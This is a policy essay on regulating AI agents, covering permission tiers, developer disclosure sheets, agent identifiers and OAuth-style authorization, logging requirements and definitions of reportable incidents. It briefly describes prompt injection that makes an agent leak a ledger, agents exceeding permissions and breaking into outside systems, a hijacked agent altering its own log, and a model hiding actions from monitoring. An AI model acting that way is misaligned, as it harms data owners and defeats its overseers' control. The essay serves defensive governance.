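In February 2026, UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published its *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, a voluntary guide by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and colleagues. It builds on NIST's general framework for AI risk and grades agents from level 0, where a person has direct control, to level 5, where the user only observes. PPC Land (2026) reports that, at levels 4 and 5, the guide calls for an emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and permissions tied to defined roles. It also applies the principle of least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task requires.

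Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority had published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* a month earlier, also voluntary. It recommends that organizations assess an agent before deployment based on factors such as its access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it has read-only or write access, and whether its actions can be reversed. It then recommends that they limit the agent's tools accordingly and require human approval at significant points, especially before irreversible actions.

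Berkeley's levels mostly describe how closely a person is involved, while Singapore's factors add how much damage a mistake could do. A regulator could combine them in three tiers:

| Tier | What the agent can do | The wholesaler's agent | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Read and draft; a person carries out every action | Drafts reminders | Access only to the records it needs |
| Middle | Act alone where a mistake does limited damage | Sends reminders to existing customers | A cap on messages, and approval for unusual ones |
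| High | Act alone where a mistake spreads widely or is hard to undo | Administers the production database | Full logs, emergency shutdown, and approval before any deletion |

The middle tier is more lenient than the Berkeley guide, which calls for human approval of any external communication. That seems excessive for eight routine reminders, since the clerk would soon approve them without reading them. An agent allowed to email anyone would belong in the high tier.

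Human approval should lower an agent's tier only if the reviewer can check the work. A database agent that asks for approval before every command formally has little autonomy, but nobody can review hundreds of commands an hour. The Berkeley guide acknowledges this problem and adds that an agent's risk is more than the sum of its functions. For example, an agent that can both read a ledger and send email could send the whole ledger to a stranger if it followed a planted instruction. A regulator therefore has to grade an agent's permissions together.

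A more serious weakness is that agents can exceed their permissions, as they did in the break-ins of 2026. Even the drafting agent could be dangerous if its model were good at escaping limits and inclined to try. Permission tiers therefore need to be combined with a capability test, so that a model with worrying results gets stronger containment in every job. The Berkeley guide also recommends treating an agent as untrusted when its reasoning is not transparent enough.

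### One model, three jobs

Suppose the wholesaler's model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, half of California's threshold and five times the EU's, and its developer earns $2 billion a year. The tests would classify the three agents as follows:

| Test | Drafts email | Sends email | Administers the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: over 10^26 operations | Model not covered | Model not covered | Model not covered |
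| EU: over 10^25 operations | Model has systemic risk | Model has systemic risk | Model has systemic risk |
| Developer revenue over $500 million | Met | Met | Met |
| EU area of use | Not high-risk | Not high-risk, but customers may have to be told that they are dealing with AI | Not high-risk, unless it is a safety component of, say, a water supply |
| Capability of the model alone | Same score | Same score | Same score |
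| Autonomy and permissions | Low | Middle | High |

Only the last test separates the three by the damage they could do. It is also the only test that depends on information the deployer holds, and a deployer has an obvious reason to choose the lower tier. The model-level tests are still useful because the developer is best placed to find and fix a dangerous tendency before thousands of deployers inherit it.

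### Agents that fit no category well

Many agents combine parts from several vendors. The wholesaler might buy its agent from a Dutch software company that uses an American model and rents a sub-agent from a third firm. SB 53 counts compute separately for each model, so two models just under the threshold stay exempt even when they work together. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model "materially" contributed. Since agents nearly always work through other software, lawyers would often dispute whether the model's contribution was material. In the EU, who supervises an agent also depends on who made its parts. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the AI Office has exclusive competence if one company provides both the model and the system. National authorities supervise most other systems, so two agents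 that do the same job could answer to different regulators. The simplest remedy would be to require whoever assembles the agent to classify it as a whole, and the deployer to reclassify it after adding a permission.

Rules about use work poorly when they target the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. SB 53 covers the release of these models because it counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment. But someone who downloads one and removes its safeguards with a little fine-tuning does not become a frontier developer, since that status depends on how much compute the person used. The Commission's guidelines have a similar gap because they generally treat a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. Permission tiers work better because they bind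 the deployer, whatever the model's origin, although criminals will not comply with them.

Agents used only inside the company that develops them may have the widest permissions, including access to training code and unreleased models. SB 53 covers some of them by requiring large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally and to send the state summaries, by default every three months. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, such as an internal recruitment agent, but exempts research, testing and development before that point. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear how it would apply to a security test that reached the internet by mistake, as some did in 2026. California's November recommendations would close part of the gap by requiring independent testing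 during training and development as well as deployment. They would also let the state cap the use of AI that designs its own successors without human input.

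## Deciding what developers must disclose

Grading agents by their permissions works only if somebody writes the permissions down. The wholesaler cannot put its database agent in the right tier, and a regulator cannot check the choice, until the developer states what the agent can do and how it behaved in tests. A disclosure standard would fix the contents of that statement. Eight items would cover most of what people need:

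| Item | What the developer would state | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The jobs it built the agent for, and jobs it advises against | The public and customers, who otherwise have only the advertising |
| Underlying model | Name, version and date of the last change | Customers and regulators, who can then trace a fault in one model to every agent that uses it |
| Tools and permissions | Every kind of action the agent can take, and which ones are on by default | Customers, before they connect it to anything, and regulators, to check its tier |
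| Tests and results | Method, date, version, permissions during the test, results, and who ran it | Regulators and large customers |
| Known failures | What went wrong in tests and in use, and what the developer changed | Customers and the public |
| Human oversight | Which actions wait for a person's approval | Customers, who have to supply the person |
| Ways to stop it | Who can stop it, how fast, and what happens to half-finished work | Customers, and third parties on the receiving end |
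| Contact for reports | An address that somebody reads, and a time limit for replying | Third parties above all |

Disclosing a contact matters because a third party often has no other way to reach someone responsible for the agent. For example, a hospital that receives a mistaken legal threat from an agent did not choose that agent and may not know who built it.

The developer cannot complete the sheet alone. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses build their own agents from templates. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product, because HubSpot cannot foresee every use and its customers cannot inspect the model. A standard could therefore have the developer publish a sheet and the deployer add a page about its own installation. The wholesaler's page might record that the agent emails only existing customers, sends at most 20 reminders a day, and stops when the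 accounts clerk presses a button. The wholesaler could keep most of that page on file for a regulator, but it should put the contact address at the foot of every email.

### What the laws and codes require

No law or code yet requires such a sheet for agents in general. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires two kinds of document, both about models. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics. According to AGORA's copy of the law, these include the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

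The other document is a transparency report, which developers must publish by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

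SB 53 thus covers purpose, contact and some tests from the list of eight. It doesn't require developers to disclose tools, permissions, approval steps or ways to stop the agent. The tests it covers concern only catastrophes, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore publish a complete and truthful report on an agent that tends to delete small companies' databases without mentioning the problem.

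New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and imposes nearly the same duties as California's law. Under the amending bill that the New York State Assembly (2026) received in January, developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the ten topics, which is slightly stricter than California's wording. Large developers must also file a statement of their owners and contacts every two years. The bill also lets the state office in charge consider further publication requirements. This is more useful for agents, because New York might be able to ask for something like the eight-item sheet without a new law. But the office could ask only the companies that the act covers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the act leaves out companies that only build applications on someone else's model.

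Illinois's SB 315 follows the same template and takes effect on the same day. From 2028 it also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party and sets rules for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from developers' own documents to independent verification. However, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it a compliance audit, and a developer with an undemanding framework may find it easy to comply. New York and Illinois can both fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

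The EU directs more of the information to people who can use it. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for model developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Meta declined to sign it. The code includes a standard form that marks whether each item is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. A Dutch company building an invoice agent would learn the model's intended uses and how to integrate it, while figures on training compute and energy would go to the authorities if they asked. Developers of models with systemic risk also send the AI Office a safety report before release. They need to publish only a summary of it, and only if that would help reduce the risk.

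The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are the EU rules closest to the eight-item sheet. Providers must give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight. But these duties have been postponed, and they would not apply to the wholesaler's agents.

The OECD runs the most international of the existing schemes. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for it. Organizations answer a public questionnaire in seven parts, on subjects such as risk evaluation, security, incident management and the labeling of AI-generated content. Twenty organizations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Fujitsu. An advantage of the framework is that companies in different countries answer the same questions.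 But participation is voluntary, the OECD does not grade the answers, and each company describes its practices as a whole, so a buyer can't look up a particular agent.

### What developers publish voluntarily

The best evidence on agents is still the 2025 AI Agent Index. Staufer and colleagues selected the 30 of 95 candidates that met their conditions at the end of December 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, without testing any agent themselves. Seven researchers divided the fields by expertise. At least one other researcher reviewed every entry, and they settled 37 disagreements by discussion. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

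Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about outside testing. Nine had published capability scores, often without safety results. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one.

Browser agents and deployed enterprise agents reach the highest levels of autonomy in the index, but developers publish less safety information about them than about chat products. Safety information was missing from 66 percent of the fields for enterprise agents and 60 percent for browser agents, compared with 44 percent for chat products. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that act autonomously did not.

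For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies that build models and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to protection for whistleblowers. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of that fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter and scored four companies, including xAI and Midjourney, for the first time. But some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for training compute, energy and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The index is also of limited help with agents, since only one of its 100 indicators, on the protocols a model supports, mentions them by name.

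Wan and colleagues noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, disclosure will probably stay mediocre unless the law requires more.

An index of published documents cannot show whether the documents are true or whether a company withheld test results. Scores also depend on how much work a company puts into answering. In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, wrote their own reports, while the researchers had to compile reports for the bottom three. Even simple counts require judgment. Staufer and colleagues give the number of agents with their own system card (a developer's published account of tests and risks) as four in most places, but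 as two in one case study.

Good documentation does not guarantee safety. Anthropic did best on the agent index's safety fields, but some of its models still broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, though the company disclosed those incidents.

### A disclosure sheet for ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites for its users, in July 2025. It is among the best-documented agents in the index. A sheet for it at the end of 2025, drawn mainly from Staufer and colleagues' case study and OpenAI's launch material, would look roughly like this:

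| Item | What the public documents support | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | General tasks on the web, within an ordinary chat | Users may not foresee when a request will lead to real actions |
| Underlying model | OpenAI's own, with a system card for the agent itself | Whether the card still applies after each later update |
| Tools and permissions | A browser and a command line on a remote virtual computer, with limited network access | The accounts and data that a particular user has connected |
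| Tests and results | Usage policy, jailbreaks, false statements, fairness, dangerous weapons, hacking and autonomy | Results for the permissions that a particular business would grant |
| Known failures | Security concerns that outsiders have reported | How often it fails in everyday use, which a card published at launch cannot contain |
| Human oversight | The user must approve sensitive steps such as a checkout, and can watch some critical actions live | How carefully users read what they approve |
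| Ways to stop it | The user can interrupt the task or take over the browser | How quickly it halts, and what becomes of an order it has half placed |
| Contact for reports | A reward program for people who find security flaws | A dedicated route for a shop that receives a mistaken order |

OpenAI could easily close some of these gaps, for instance by publishing a stopping time and a contact for affected businesses. The missing information about connected accounts and particular permissions belongs on the deployer's page. Reporting failure rates in everyday use would take more work, because OpenAI would have to keep collecting them and updating the sheet.

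The same sheet for most other agents would be much emptier. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, and no outside testing. HubSpot had a security firm test Breeze but disclosed neither the method nor the results. Ticking a box marked "tested" for Breeze would be nearly useless, so a standard should require developers to disclose the method, the result and the version tested.

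### Secrets, attackers and unread paperwork

Developers object that disclosure would give away trade secrets, which is a weak objection to most of the sheet. The secrets that companies guard most closely concern training data and methods, and the sheet covers neither. A competitor can find out which tools an agent has by buying a subscription.

Detailed test results and the design of safeguards are a harder case, and California's SB 53 has a reasonable rule for them. A developer may black out whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. The weakness is that the law lets the developer make these cuts without anyone else's prior approval.

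Tiered access would reduce the need for cuts. The public could see the short sheet, customers could see fuller test results under a confidentiality agreement, and regulators could see everything. The EU's form already works somewhat like this. So do the summaries of internal-use risks that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must limit them to staff who need to know, and the state's public records law doesn't require it to release them. But developers could use tiers as an excuse to withhold information from third parties, who are neither customers nor officials. The contact address and the ways to stop an agent should therefore always be public.

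Helping attackers is a more serious worry, because they can try any failure a developer discloses. Security researchers usually handle this by telling the developer first and publishing after a fix or a set period, often 90 days. Delay alone is not enough for prompt injection, which nobody knows how to prevent completely. But a developer can publish the type and frequency of a failure without explaining how to reproduce it. For example, disclosing that text planted on a web page made an agent leak data in 3 of 100 trials helps buyers a lot without helping attackers much.

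Secrecy also protects customers less than it seems to. In 2025 security researchers showed that Comet could follow commands in the text of a malicious web page. Attackers can run similar experiments on any agent they can subscribe to, but the wholesaler's clerk has neither the time nor the skill. Without a published list, the clerk may learn of a weakness only after attackers do.

Good evidence supports the complaint that nobody reads disclosures. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network, and 98 percent missed a clause in its terms that required them to give up their first-born child as payment. Accounts clerks probably wouldn't read a 40-page system card for an invoice agent any more carefully.

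A disclosure with few readers can still be useful if they are people such as purchasing managers, insurers, journalists or regulators. These readers need to compare many agents quickly, and long documents in different formats make that very slow. The 2025 transparency index took a year to produce. Wan and colleagues found AI agents helpful in searching for information on companies' practices, but still had to review every result by hand.

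A machine-readable format would remove much of that work. Each developer would publish the eight items as data with fixed field names, in the same place on its website, and date every change. The wholesaler's purchasing software could then reject any agent that by default sends email without approval. A regulator could get an alert when a developer adds a payment tool or replaces the model. Software could also compare a Korean sheet with a Brazilian one without translating pages of prose. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a mainly Chinese group with some foreign members, calls for safety commitments that countries can check, compare and track over time, and a common format would be an easy first step.

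Software can detect an empty field but not a false answer. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and the developer's own framework, and it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A standard for agents would also have to cover ordinary claims, such as a claim that the stop button also halts any sub-agents, which a tester could check in an afternoon.

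## Identifying agents and recording what they do

A disclosure sheet describes a product, and thousands of businesses may run the same product with different permissions. The hospital that received a mistaken legal threat needs to know which installation sent it, who ran that installation, and what the agent had read and done beforehand. Similarly, in aviation, a type certificate covers the design of the Boeing 787, while a tail number lets an investigator find one aircraft's maintenance and incident history.

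*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each AI "instance" an ID, similar to an aircraft's tail number. An instance is roughly one user's session with a system. The paper assigns IDs to instances because two instances of the same model can behave very differently if someone has hijacked one or given it different instructions. Each ID contains a unique identifier and links to further information, such as the system card, past incidents, and any agents that the instance created or that created it.

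Existing identifiers don't reliably show which agent took an action. An access token for a booking site identifies a user or a device, but only to that site. IP addresses change, and several people may share one. Email servers can check which domain sent a message, so the hospital could confirm that the threat came from the wholesaler, but not which of the wholesaler's agents wrote it.

An identifier does not have to reveal a person's name to everyone who sees it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a license plate, which can be traced to a driver only through a registry. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when there are legal grounds, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

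In one scenario from the paper on IDs, a fraudster's agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies and has them phone victims. If the telephone company had required an ID from each sub-agent, police could follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could also trace IP addresses, so the IDs would mainly save time. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found it too early to judge whether such schemes would work at scale.

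### How an agent proves who it is and what it may do

Much of the protocol work since then adapts methods that companies already use for ordinary software. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026) describes how these methods would fit together. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, who work for companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, wrote the draft, and an IETF working group has adopted it.

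Each agent gets one identifier, combining its organization's domain with a name for the agent. Anyone could copy a name, so the organization also issues a credential, a signed file that links the identifier to a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's software keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign requests, and other systems check the signatures with the public key. Before issuing the credential, the organization can check that the agent's software is unaltered and running where it should. The language model must never see the credential, since text planted by an attacker could cause the model to reveal it.

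The credential only identifies the agent. To control what the agent may do, the draft uses OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets an app read someone's calendar without learning their password. When the invoice agent needs the ledger, it asks an authorization server, which gets the clerk's consent and issues an access token. The token can name the agent and the clerk, limit the agent to reading unpaid invoices, and expire in an hour. The ledger software checks the token's signature, expiry time and limits, and records both names.

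When an organization cancels a credential, the cancellation has to reach every system that accepts it. Kasselman and colleagues prefer credentials that expire quickly, so that the organization can decline to renew them instead. This is easier to run, but a hijacked agent keeps its access until the credential expires. A one-hour lifetime is probably acceptable for a credential used to read invoices, but far too long for one used to delete a production database. In that case, the software should check that the credential is still valid before each deletion.

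Everyday practice is much cruder. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post based partly on public comments, describes people sharing their own passwords with agents, or giving them keys that last for months and work for anyone who holds a copy. If the wholesaler's database agent logged in as the clerk and deleted a table, the records would show that the clerk had done it.

NIST is working on guidance. In February, its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict which ones it will need, and what should happen when an agent combines data that its user is allowed to see separately but not together. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since published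 a summary of them and now takes comments on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The first phase covers agents inside an enterprise and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not help the hospital.

### Following one purchase

Standards for agent payments are further along. Google contributed its *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, whose working groups on agent authentication and payments are developing it. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from companies such as Google, OpenAI, Mastercard and Visa chair these groups.

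Suppose the clerk tells a purchasing agent to buy 50 rolls of shipping labels by Friday, from either of two suppliers, for at most €200. Under version 0.2 of the specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts two "mandates," one for what it may buy and one for how it may pay. They contain the clerk's limits, the agent's public key and, ideally, an expiry time.
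2. A screen shows the limits to the clerk, who signs both mandates. Ordinary code must run this screen, with no language model involved, so that the clerk signs exactly what it displays.
3. The agent finds the labels for €180, and the supplier sends it a signed description of the order.
4. The agent signs final versions of both mandates with its own key. Each contains a hash of the order, a short code computed from its contents, so nobody can substitute a different order later.
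5. The company that holds the wholesaler's card details checks the payment mandate against the clerk's limits and releases a payment credential.
6. The supplier checks the purchase mandate in the same way, and its payment processor checks that the credential is meant for this order.
7. The supplier and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If 500 rolls arrive, the mandates and receipts show whether the clerk approved 500, the supplier accepted an order beyond the limits, or the warehouse sent too many. But the checks only compare an order with its limits, so if the agent picked labels from a permitted supplier at a permitted price that didn't fit the wholesaler's printer, every signature would still be valid. The specification also leaves others to decide how long to keep this evidence and how to settle the dispute.

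Authorization is harder to trace when one agent passes work to another. AP2 does not yet cover handing a mandate to a second agent. Reece (2026) explains in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that today's tokens were designed for a single organization's systems and a small number of handovers. No standard defines a portable record of which agent used whose credential, for what, and through which intermediaries, according to *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), one of several dozen individual IETF drafts on the subject. In June 2026, the IETF's OAuth group formally took up the subject of agents that act for users. Whatever it produces should at least ensure that each handover can narrow an agent's permissions but never widen them.

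### What a useful log holds

Signed mandates record what the clerk authorized. To find out why the agent chose the wrong labels, an investigator needs a log of the steps in between. Pustozerova and colleagues list what it should contain, and for the label purchase the main entries would be:

| Entry | In this purchase | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and other input | The clerk's request and every page the model received | Whether a supplier's page contained planted instructions |
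| Tool calls | Each search and order, with its result and the identity the agent used | What the agent did, and under whose name |
| Memory reads and writes | A note from March that one supplier is "preferred" | When a false note entered the memory, and from where |
| Delegation | A sub-agent that compared prices, its permissions and its messages | Which agent made the mistake |
| Autonomy | The approvals that the settings required and those that the clerk gave | Whether anyone had a chance to stop the order |

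The log also needs to record the versions of the model, tools and data sources. Pustozerova and colleagues want a full copy of any source that the agent can change, because a version number would not show what the source contained at the time. Entries must also make sense to a reader. Agents that operate a browser may record clicks as positions on the screen, which somebody has to translate into descriptions such as "pressed the approve button."

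A hijacked agent may alter its own log, so separate software should write the entries to storage that the agent can't change. Each entry can include a hash of the one before it, so that a later deletion breaks the sequence. A second copy held by someone else also helps. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company running an agent can see all its inputs and outputs, while a tool's provider sees only the requests to its own service. Investigators can compare the two logs and examine any request that appears in the provider's log but not in the agent's.

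### The EU's six-month minimum

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Article 19). Deployers have the same duty (Article 26(6)). These requirements, postponed along with the other high-risk duties, start on December 2, 2027 for the listed areas of use and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. They would not cover the wholesaler's agents.

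Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the articles do not specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, so a provider might comply with a log that omits most of what the table above lists. A European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight may fill that gap, but according to Nannini and colleagues, it was still a confidential working draft in early 2026.

Six months may also be too short. Suppose an attacker plants a false bank account number in the purchasing agent's memory in January, and the agent first pays into that account in September. A company that deletes logs after six months will have a record of the payment but not of who planted the number.

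The cost of storage does not justify deleting logs that early. For example, if an agent service makes 200 tool calls per task and logs 5 KB per call, each task produces 1 MB of logs. A million tasks a day would produce 1 TB a day, or about 180 TB over six months. Storing that much would cost about $3,600 a month at $20 per terabyte per month, which is roughly what large cloud companies charge for ordinary storage. Storing two years of logs would cost less than $15,000 a month, a small expense for a business handling a million tasks a day.

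The cost of storing logs depends heavily on what the software saves. Models usually receive the whole conversation again with every call. If the conversation grew by 5 KB per call and the log stored all of it each time, one task would take about 100 MB instead of 1 MB, and keeping six months of logs would cost around $360,000 a month. Saving only what is new in each call avoids this and still lets an investigator rebuild what the model received, provided the log also records any point at which the software cut or summarized the conversation.

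The retention period could differ by type of entry. Records of memory writes are small, and it would make sense to keep them for as long as the memory exists and for some time afterwards. In their paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues note that a user may start a new agent with an old one's memory, so these records may have to outlast the agent that made them.

### Missing, forged and borrowed identifiers

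Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no provider to attach an ID, and a criminal will not volunteer one. The paper on IDs therefore proposes that banks, telephone companies and similar services ask for an ID, starting with large payments and contact with people. These services would still admit agents without an ID but would tightly limit their requests. For honest people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest a free automatic issuer, like the one that made encrypted websites easy to set up. The paper on agent infrastructure also suggests giving identified agents faster access through a separate channel as an incentive.

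Identifying agents should work reasonably well where a service stands between the agent and its target, as in payments, but less well on the open web. An agent that operates a browser can pass for a person, and the puzzles websites use to tell the two apart are unreliable. NIST expects consumer agents to be especially hard to identify, because a user who shares a password lets the agent impersonate them. It proposes making the secure method easier than sharing a password.

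A forger could alter an ID in transit, invent one, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures expose invented IDs. Attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent is harder to prevent, and the best defense is to make the agent prove with each request that it holds the matching private key. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from an engineer at Anthropic, also forbids giving an old identifier to a new agent, because the new agent would inherit its predecessor's record.

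None of this stops an owner from lending an agent to someone else. An innocent business could also be blamed for what a thief did with its ID. Chan and colleagues therefore warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, and the wholesaler's best defense may be its own log.

### Surveillance and leaking logs

The strongest objection to identifiers and logs is that they record people as well as software. The logs of an assistant that books medical appointments, answers messages and does the shopping are a detailed record of its owner's life. Advertisers could track the assistant's identifier across sites, as they do with cookies, and a government could demand the owner's name. Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity could also deter whistleblowers.

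Investigators want an identifier that connects one agent's actions across many services, but that connection also threatens privacy. OpenID Connect, a common login standard, can give each website a different code for the same person. As a compromise, an intermediary could do the same for agents and match the codes only for an authorized investigation. Two victims of the same agent could not then discover the connection by themselves. This tradeoff seems right for a personal assistant, but a company's purchasing agent could reasonably use one public identifier everywhere.

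The intermediary would be a tempting target for thieves and governments. The paper on infrastructure leaves open who may ask it for a name and on what grounds. An international standard would have to settle both questions. Otherwise, a Moroccan hospital's chance of getting an answer about a Portuguese wholesaler would depend on local rules.

AP2 limits what each party sees. The label supplier receives the purchase mandate but not the payment mandate, which contains the clerk's budget. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes a companion system from Mastercard that also gives each party its own view of what the user approved.

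The paper on visibility proposes giving access to logs in proportion to need. A regulator studying a whole market might get only totals, while someone investigating a single purchase could get the identifiable record after showing a compelling reason. Another option is to monitor agents as they run and store nothing, but this catches only problems that somebody can recognize at the time. Some cloud companies already offer business customers an option with almost no logging, and in 2024 Google's kept records for 72 hours. A deployer with such a contract would have to keep its own log to have any evidence.

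Logs can also leak secrets. NIST reports that people often leave keys and tokens in logs as readable text, so anyone who can open the log can use them. Pustozerova and colleagues want investigators to be able to trace the token behind each tool call. A hash of the token is enough for that, so the software can remove the token itself before saving the entry. Customers' names and messages are harder to handle, because an investigator may need them but EU data protection law requires companies to keep no more personal data than necessary. The wholesaler could encrypt that text separately, require two people to open it, and delete it earlier than the record of what the agent did.

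## Defining a reportable incident and setting deadlines

Logs help outsiders only after somebody tells them that an agent went wrong. A reporting rule requires companies to tell them, and it must define which events count and how soon a report is due. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests that the definition matters more than the deadline, although deadlines are easier to compare. California's emergency office concluded that the state's AI law did not require anyone to report the break-in.

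### What counts as an incident

The OECD published the broadest definitions in 2024. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is something that could plausibly lead to such harm. Neither definition depends on anyone's intent or on which limits the system broke. "Hazard" covers near misses but also a badly configured agent that hasn't done anything yet, so a duty to report every hazard would have no obvious limit.

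The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more narrowly and excludes near misses. The incident or malfunction must lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

California's threshold is higher still. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident," and three of them require actual harm. One is a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The other two are a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model or after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer whose frontier model was stolen would therefore not have to report the theft to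 the state unless someone was injured or killed.

The remaining kind of incident requires no harm. It occurs when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk."

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) is a voluntary US federal guide for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, written by the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The operator's limits on the agent may be explicit or implicit, and an incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near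 miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Four events, three at the wholesaler and one at a model developer, show how far apart the definitions are:

| Event | OECD | EU "serious incident" | California | Federal guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The database agent deletes a month of orders after its owner told it to change nothing | Incident | Yes, if the damage is serious | No | Control incident |
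| The agent tries to delete them, but a permission check blocks it | Hazard | No | No | Near miss |
| The invoice agent obeys text planted in an email and sends the ledger to a stranger | Incident | Probably, as a breach of data protection law | No | No, because an attacker instructed it |
| A developer's model hides its actions from monitoring during ordinary work, and nobody is hurt | Hazard | No | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Control incident |

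Harm is the easiest reporting trigger to apply, because a company usually knows when it has suffered a loss, such as a month of orders. But a report triggered by harm comes too late to prevent it. Requiring a report when an agent exceeds its limits gives earlier warning, provided somebody has written those limits down. Otherwise, a company could argue for weeks about whether its agent broke an "implicit" policy.

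Intent is the worst trigger of the three, because it takes an investigation to establish. California's law requires a judgment about deception before any report is due. The federal guide's test depends on who instructed the agent, not on what the agent intended. It treats an agent that follows a planted instruction as instructed, so it excludes one of the most common ways agents go wrong. NIST's older definition of a cybersecurity incident would usually cover the stolen ledger, but the clerk who discovers the leak may not know whether an attacker or the agent caused it. An international rule should count the incident in either case and leave the cause to the full report.

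### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

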